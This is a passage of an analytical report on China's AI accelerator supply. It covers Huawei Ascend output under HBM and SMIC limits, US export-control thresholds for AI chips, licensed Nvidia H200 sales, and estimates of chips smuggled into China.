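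Chinese behaviour also suggests a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Huawei's product decisions are better evidence, because a negotiating position can be tactical. Its highest-volume chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, a cut Huawei would have had little reason to make if it had enough HBM.

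The opposing argument places more emphasis on SMIC's limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei has reached a ceiling because SMIC is stuck at 7 nm. It adds that Huawei's planned chips appear to be a step backwards, which could mean that Chinese factories are struggling to make high-performing chips at scale. The 950's design gives this some support. Its logic dies are 40% smaller than the 910C's, many of which TSMC made, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because large ones from SMIC fail too often.

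The two sides are partly answering different questions. More HBM would let Huawei ship more chips today, but it wouldn't make each chip faster. Epoch AI separates the two effects by comparing Nvidia with the part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per GB of HBM

In 2026 the gap in computing power is nearly 200-fold, which combines a 73-fold gap in HBM with Nvidia's 2.7-fold advantage in computing per gigabyte. Epoch expects the overall gap to be about 100-fold by 2028. Chinese memory makers would narrow the HBM gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips would raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9-fold.

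SMIC could then become the limit again. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. Unless better designs or higher clock speeds make up the difference, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950. SMIC's comfortable capacity margin would shrink quickly if Huawei also made several times as many chips.

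The evidence suggests that HBM supply limits how many accelerators China can make in 2026, while SMIC's older process better explains why those chips provide so little total computing power.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI bases its forecast on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others compete for supply, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

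The near-term estimates depend heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch treats each wafer figure as the rate reached at the end of the year and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. If CXMT instead ran 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, with no delay, the estimate for that year would be nearly a million 950DTs rather than 240,000.

On the central estimate, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM reaches just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei's share is higher when measured by memory bandwidth, at 3.2%, because Nvidia has improved bandwidth more slowly than arithmetic speed. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

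The 1% figure understates what China could make from its own parts, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. In 2026 the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together provide about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, although some of their other components may come from abroad. Huawei's published plans don't show it continuing with LPDDR-type memory through 2029, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM is severely short.

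Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above outside estimates of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. HBM capacity would then be 18 times the level expected at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e, compared with roughly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. The calculation depends on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, so it is much less reliable than the 2028 forecast.

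### Evidence for a faster rise

Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate it knew of, and IDC later counted 812,000. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, yet it shipped 572,000 in the first half alone. They had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. Their reasoning about HBM may have been right, but Huawei found customers for a chip that didn't need HBM.

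However, the Council's argument about the gap between Huawei and Nvidia didn't depend on an accurate count of Ascend chips. The Council calculated that even 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 would give Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second.

CXMT has the money to grow faster than expected. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and three more that it is building or negotiating could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel and colleagues had expected 490,000 by 2030. The new Shanghai factory, which should be two to three times the size of the Hefei base, is due to reach volume production in 2027.

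CXMT may devote much less of this capacity to HBM than Huawei would like. Its main business, ordinary DRAM, earns a gross margin of nearly 85%, and its prospectus lists no HBM project. A wafer used for HBM will probably earn less than one used for ordinary DRAM while most of the HBM stacks fail. Beijing could press CXMT to make HBM anyway, but the company would give up some very profitable sales.

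CXMT has made early progress on HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It plans to start production although only 20–30% of its output works so far (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, according to CNews. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple its working output from the same wafers. CNews also reports that CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and that its version performs more like the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could begin in 2027.

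Huawei is also building its own manufacturing network. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and its toolmaking affiliate SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues cite reports that factories linked to Huawei could produce more than SMIC by 2026, and they believe Huawei owns and operates these factories. If so, forecasts based on SMIC alone will miss a large part of China's logic capacity. The extra dies would add few accelerators while HBM is scarce, but they would let Huawei expand accelerator production quickly once CXMT solves its yield problems.

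Huawei has also brought its next chip forward, and now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule. Huawei expects each generation to double the performance of the one before, so an early switch could raise its total computing power even if the number of chips stayed the same. However, the launch dates don't show how many chips Huawei will be able to produce, and it admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

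None of this seems likely to bring Huawei close to Nvidia by 2028. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, 100,000 HBM wafers a month at CXMT would support about 1% of Nvidia's output. Reaching 10% would take about a million wafers a month, far more than CXMT's planned capacity for all its memory. Otherwise, Huawei would have to get much more computing power per gigabyte of memory, build far more chips without HBM, or obtain enormous amounts of foreign memory.

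After 2030, much depends on Huawei's LogicFolding technique, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei already uses it in a mass-produced phone chip, the Kirin 9050, and says that transistor density rose by 53.5%, according to the state-run Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026).

Accelerators will be much harder to stack than phone chips because their dies are larger. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Epoch AI calculates that about half of all two-die stacks would work for the phone chip but only about 1% for the large dies, before counting any bonding failures. Testing the dies and discarding bad ones before bonding would avoid much of the loss from pairing good dies with bad ones, but seven out of eight large dies would still go to waste. Huawei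 doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

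## Accelerators made on older processes or without standard packaging and memory

Huawei's Ascend chips contain no leading-edge logic, and its highest-volume model for 2026 also lacks HBM. An estimate of accelerator supply based only on 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM would miss most of China's output and several American designs. Excluding gaming cards, chips made on older processes or without standard packaging and memory supplied roughly 7% of the accelerator computing power sold in 2025, counting only those with usable evidence. They can replace newer chips fairly well for running finished models, but less well for training new ones.

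### Five chips that a narrow count would miss

| Chip | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Input that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm-class | HBM | Outside TSMC | HBM |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 7 nm-class | Probably similar to phone memory | Outside TSMC | None |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | On the logic die | Conventional | None |
| AMD MI250X | 6 nm | HBM | Bridges instead of CoWoS | HBM |
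| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5 nm family | Graphics memory | Conventional | Leading-edge wafers |

An HBM count would include Huawei's 910C, but only in the residual, because Epoch AI's component model doesn't cover Huawei. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 also combines 7 nm-class logic with HBM. Huawei and Cambricon together supplied about 560,000 H100e in 2025. Based on IDC's shipment figures, other Chinese vendors shipped about 720,000 chips. If each was as fast as a Siyuan 590, they would add about 190,000 H100e.

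Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which uses GDDR7 graphics memory. Both chips are rated at 2 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and have a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950PR should provide more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

Groq, an American start-up, designed its first chip to work without separate memory chips. GlobalFoundries made the chip on a 14 nm process, and it keeps a model's parameters in 230 MB of memory on the logic die. Groq rates it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 38% of an H100's speed, so a chip made on an old process isn't always slow. Its main drawback is its small memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at one byte each, so it fits on one H100 but would need at least 305 Groq chips.

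Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Buyers of the accelerators that Epoch tracks paid a little under $20,000 per H100e that year. At that price, $500 million would buy about 25,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the year's sales. Even if Groq's customers got four times as much computing power for their money, its share would be 1%. Nvidia has since taken over much of Groq's business and ordered the Groq 3 LPU from Samsung, so this group of accelerators could grow quickly without using any of TSMC's capacity.

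Tracking only CoWoS misses accelerators such as AMD's MI250X. About 38,000 of these chips power Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. At 8-bit precision, each has about a fifth of an H100's performance, so the whole machine comes to roughly 7,000 H100e. The number of accelerators made without CoWoS will grow as Google and Amazon move some of their chips to Intel's packaging. An analyst who tracked only CoWoS might then see Google's orders fall and wrongly conclude that it was getting fewer TPUs.

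Gaming cards are the largest group by rated computing power. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in 2022 at $1,599, with a third of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, or about $4,800 per H100e. Nvidia's gaming revenue was about $11 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. At that price per H100e, this revenue would equal about 2.3 million H100e, compared with very roughly 3.5 million H100e of accelerators sold in 2024.

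Hardly any of the computing power in gaming cards is available to AI developers, because most of the cards are in gamers' homes. An RTX 4090 also has only 24 GB of memory and no fast link to other cards. Epoch leaves gaming cards out of its data, citing their small share of Nvidia's revenue. Revenue understates the cards' rated computing power, but they are far less useful for large AI models than that rating suggests.

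### Whether the omitted vendors hold under 10%

Epoch AI thinks the vendors missing from its sales data probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, or at most about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. It bases this partly on supply estimates for HBM and CoWoS, which make a large unknown vendor of conventional accelerators unlikely. Those estimates don't cover chips like Groq's, which use neither.

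Revenue is a better test for unconventional chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100e. Even at that low price, an overlooked vendor would have needed about $12 billion of sales to supply 2 million H100e. That is more than twice AMD's accelerator revenue in 2024, and both the vendor and its customers would have struggled to hide it. The Chinese vendors that Epoch omits are the most likely gap, but their 190,000 H100e were less than 2% of sales in 2025. The 10% limit therefore appears to hold for that year.

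### Replacing one strong chip with several weaker ones

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 B200s in one rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two systems' computation, memory and power. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) gives the ratios for their networks.

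| Measure | CloudMatrix ÷ NVL72 | 910Cs needed to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computation (300 and 180 petaFLOPS) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Network bandwidth within the system | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Network bandwidth to other systems | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Power | 4.1 | not applicable |

CloudMatrix has 5.33 times as many chips, and the last column is 5.33 divided by each ratio. A buyer needs 3.2 Ascends to match one B200 if arithmetic limits the job, but only 1.5 if the aim is to fit a large model into memory. Ascends compare less well when a job can use 4-bit numbers, which the 910C doesn't support. A B300 is about 3.2 times as fast as a 910C when both work at 8 bits, but nearly ten times as fast when the B300 uses 4 bits.

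CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's NVL72 for the same amount of arithmetic. If an NVL72 draws 140 kilowatts, Ascend chips doing the same work would draw an extra 210 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $150,000 a year, or 4–5% of the $3.2–3.5 million that SemiAnalysis estimates for the Nvidia rack. The extra power matters more where electricity is scarce, but Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that it isn't scarce in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has.

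Huawei's system does best at networking. Both systems are "non-blocking", meaning all their chips can send data at full speed at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that sending data between servers in Huawei's system, instead of within a server, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. A 910C can send only about 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for a Blackwell GPU, but it keeps that speed across all 384 chips. In Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, each GPU's speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second once data leaves the rack, according to Epoch AI.

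Huawei needs 6,912 optical transceivers per system to do this. Nvidia announced a similar 256-GPU system in 2022 but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie.

Huawei's next system, planned for late 2026, will connect 8,192 Ascend 950s. Its rated 8-bit speed should match that of about 23 Nvidia GB300 racks. Huawei can't keep the network non-blocking at that size, so distant chips have to share links. Performance will therefore depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how much the shared links slow the system.

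### Inference and training

Inference, or running a trained model, is fairly easy to divide among weaker chips. A company can serve twice as many users by adding a second group of chips that never communicates with the first. Each group only has to hold the model and respond quickly enough.

The type of chip that works best depends on the stage of inference. In the first stage, "prefill", the chips process the user's whole prompt at once. In the second, "decode", they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, for every user it is serving at that moment. Its arithmetic units stay fully busy only if:

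2 × users served at once ≥ operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

The 950PR can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, or 625 operations per byte. It would need more than 310 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy during decode. The 950DT has the same logic dies but reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so 125 users would be enough. This calculation ignores the stored text of each conversation, which also takes up bandwidth. During prefill, a chip can apply each parameter to thousands of prompt tokens after reading it once, so slow memory slows it much less. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

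Huawei's chips are also better value for decode than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Training is harder to spread across weaker chips because they all have to work on the same model. In a common arrangement, each chip processes part of a batch of data, and then the chips combine their results before starting the next batch:

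time per batch ≈ total arithmetic ÷ (number of chips × speed of each) + data each chip exchanges ÷ its network speed

Replacing every B200 with 3.2 Ascends leaves the first term unchanged. The second term more than doubles, because each Ascend exchanges about as much data as a B200 but has less than half the network speed. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by exchanging data while the chips are still calculating. More chips also mean more breakdowns, and one breakdown can interrupt the whole run.

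Software has been at least as big an obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu AI's documents record training on Ascends, so the problem can be overcome.

### The American thresholds

US export rules measure a chip's speed by its TPP (trillions of operations per second × bit length). If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Two well-known chips come out as follows:

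Ascend 910B: 320 × 16 = 5,120

Nvidia H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16/14 nm and below. Without a density limit, a vendor could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit.

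| Export class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400–4,800 with a density of 1.6–5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2–5.92 |
| 3A090.c | HBM with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside these classes. Its TPP is just below 2,400 and its die measures 814 mm², so its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. But the H20 reads memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at decode. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it also required a licence for any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security considers exports to China case by case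 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

A chip with uncertain specifications can fall on either side of a threshold, depending on which figure is used. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400, which gives a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400. The Siyuan 590 has a TPP of 4,096 based on the 8-bit figure that Epoch AI uses, and 5,520 based on a reported 16-bit figure.

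Export rules are looser for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. The limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't restrict phone memory, which has far less bandwidth per unit of area.

In January 2025, after Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC through an intermediary, the bureau issued a separate rule for foundries and packaging companies. They must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below belongs in class 3A090.a, unless the bureau has approved its designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". The rule originally also let a foundry or approved packager overcome the presumption if the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

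Groq's first chip shows how imperfect that test was. It has 26.8 billion transistors but a TPP of 6,000. Passing the test would have meant that its manufacturer no longer had to presume it was a controlled accelerator, but exporting it to China would still have required a licence.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome the presumption for other designers' chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers based outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries can no longer qualify as authorized. Israeli designers, for example, now need the bureau's specific approval.

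None of these rules can stop companies from making chips such as the 950PR in China. The bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US rules because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. It has no practical way to enforce this inside China, so it can only slow production by restricting equipment and parts.

The chip thresholds also don't stop anyone from combining many weaker chips. About seven H20s have the rated speed of one H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls rely on restricted buyers being unable to do this, but include no way to prevent it. The November rule does count the combined performance of chips when a data centre provides computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as a total TPP of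 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s. But the licence requirement applies only to chips already in the controlled classes.

### Whether older chips matter at the frontier

Whether older chips are practical depends heavily on the size of the training run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 910Cs and achieves 30% of their rated 16-bit speed.

| Operations needed for training | 910Cs needed | CloudMatrix systems |
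|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (where the EU AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities") | 5,500 | 14 |
| 10²⁶ | 55,000 | 143 |
| 10²⁷ | 550,000 | 1,430 |

A large Chinese company could easily carry out a run of 10²⁵ operations, but a run of 10²⁷ would take almost all the 910C chips that Huawei made in 2025.

The argument against older chips is that the computing power needed for frontier training is growing faster than they can supply. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the number of 910Cs needed for a frontier training run would grow tenfold in 20 months, while Epoch expects Huawei's total output to grow by only about two thirds in 2026. Better chips won't make up the difference soon, because Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027.

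The opposing argument is that the computing power needed to reproduce a given capability falls over time. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, a model that would take 550,000 910Cs today would take about 34,000 in four years. Better software could also get more out of the same chips. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, changing the inference software raised the output of the same Nvidia rack almost fivefold.

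Owners of newer chips benefit from better algorithms too, so efficiency gains alone won't bring a developer with older chips to the frontier. The evidence supports the sceptics' view of who will lead in training. But older chips could let a developer reproduce a dangerous capability a few years after it first appears, and then run the model for many users. A government that wants to keep such a capability out of reach therefore has more reason to track older chips than one that only wants to preserve a lead.

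A documented training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, entirely on 7 nm-class chips, would be the best evidence against the sceptics, especially if the developer published the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of rated speed the chips achieved. If that share was close to what Nvidia clusters achieve, the remaining obstacle would be the number of chips. The sceptics' case would be stronger if Chinese developers with plenty of Ascends kept choosing Nvidia for training. Epoch AI says Chinese developers still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, but Ascends are too scarce for this preference to settle the question yet. For inference, independent tests of cost and response time on Huawei's 8,192-chip system would be more informative than its rated speed.

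## Smuggled chips, licensed sales to China and chips rented abroad

Chinese developers can get Nvidia chips by buying those the US government allows, buying smuggled ones or renting chips in other countries. Nvidia books revenue whichever route a chip takes, so its worldwide sales total can be correct even when the totals for individual countries are wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting the central estimate would raise Chinese customers' share of the world total from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, without changing the total itself.

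### Billing address, site and user

An AI accelerator can be billed to one country, installed in a second and used from a third. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore buys servers, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Nvidia's revenue by billing address would list the sale under Singapore, a survey of data centres would count the chips in Malaysia, and a dataset of users would list them under China.

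In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue, but products shipped there brought in less than 2%, according to its annual report. Customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices.

Import records and site counts can also differ for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't check.

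### Legal sales from the A100 to the H200

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers probably bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first American controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. It has never published its revenue from them, so Epoch infers the number sold from Chinese purchases in that period. The controls of October 2023 covered these chips too, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20.

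China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, or about 220,000 H100e. This is more than half of the 400,000 H100e that Epoch estimates Nvidia has sold to China through official channels since 2022. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then limited imports, so US permission no longer guaranteed that Chinese buyers could get the chips.

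The H200 is a much bigger concession, because one H200 has the rated speed of about seven H20s. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

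- Sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home.
- Buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

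The second condition could be very restrictive. If regulators counted only H200s, selling 2 million to China would require sales of 4 million to American customers, who have mostly moved on to Blackwell chips.

### Approvals and deliveries

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). The stock included 100,000 GH200 "superchips". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that each contains two H200s, which would bring the stock to 800,000 GPUs, but the standard GH200 has only one.

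Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) put deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent at about 10,000 each. Their US licences probably allowed up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A licensed sale to a Chinese company therefore doesn't necessarily put a chip in China.

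By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC* gives a planned price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's reported revenue would correspond to at most about 89,000 H200s.

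| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | over 2 million |
| American licences | up to 1 million, if all ten approved companies had the same allowance |
| Stock in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, reported in July | under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 89,000 |
| Reported deliveries | about 10,000 each to several companies |

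The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported licensed sales. Kessler's statement implies that hardly any had arrived before mid-July, so earlier quarters can't account for the difference. Nvidia may still own most of the chips, or Reuters' two anonymous sources may have overstated the number. Subtracting 89,000 from the 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025 leaves 611,000, so the chips in Hong Kong could be mostly old stock. But Nvidia also sold H200s elsewhere and planned to make more, so the match may be a coincidence.

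Weak demand probably does not explain the small deliveries. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. A count of H200s alone would leave out these slower cards, which Nvidia can sell under the existing rules and which may become the larger legal trade.

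### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China in 2023. Its later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

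CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation of two smuggling routes, small purchases through resellers and larger purchases by cloud companies that send on part of what they buy. The researchers based the ranges for inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, on reported cases. The weakest part of the method is extrapolating from those cases to the whole trade, because reporters find smugglers who talk to them or make mistakes, and nobody knows how typical those smugglers are.

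The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock suggested a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is the same order of magnitude as the model's median, but it measures chips on sale at one moment rather than chips imported in a year. Several sellers may also have advertised the same chips, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

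Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from chips leaving legitimate sales channels and once from chips on sale in China. For the first, it takes the publicly alleged cases of 2024 and 2025, discounts them for false reports and for chips that never arrived, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

smuggled computing power = computing power in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

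This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. Epoch's central detection rate is about 25%, so the discounted cases add up to roughly 130,000 H100e. The same cases would imply about 1.3 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and 165,000 at 80%. Epoch based its choice partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), crimes that may have little in common with chip smuggling. It also gives the upper end of its detection-rate range inconsistently, as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

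The rate could be higher than 25%, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of past shipments. But it could also be lower, because American enforcement is small compared with the trade. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the BIS budget for enforcing all export controls was $55 million a year.

Epoch estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median is 700,000 H100e, but the interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million because multiplying a large number of sellers by a large volume per seller gives a very large total.

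The estimates agree better on the number of chips than on their computing power. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025, with these results:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Total H100e, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

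Epoch's total is higher mainly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The agreement between the three estimates is only weak support for any of them, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its method for the Chinese market and several input ranges from CNAS.

None of these totals includes the smuggled memory that Huawei puts in its own accelerators.

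### What prosecutors have established

Court cases give a minimum for smuggling, and the minimum proven so far is tiny. The table's H100e figure for the $510 million of servers is calculated on the assumption that they had the same mix of chips as the whole Supermicro case. The other figures are Epoch AI's.

| Evidence | Case | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Plea deal | Hao Global | 1,776 |
| Indictment: servers that prosecutors say reached China | Supermicro employees, $510 million | about 29,000 |
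| Indictment: all servers sold to the intermediary | Supermicro employees, $2.5 billion | about 141,000 |
| Press reports of missing GPUs | Megaspeed | about 111,000 |
| All public allegations that Epoch counts | 12 cases | about 282,000 |

The plea deal covers 0.3% of Epoch's central estimate. Prosecutors have made much larger allegations against the Supermicro employees, but no court has ruled on them. The indictment says that brokers diverted most of the intermediary's servers to China, so Epoch assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth went there. Epoch considers the Megaspeed evidence much weaker and allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

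The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of the computing power in the allegations. Epoch's estimate from known cases would drop sharply if defence lawyers showed that most of the Supermicro servers had stayed outside China, or if Megaspeed accounted for its missing GPUs. Discovering another case of that size would raise it just as sharply.

### What customs records can show

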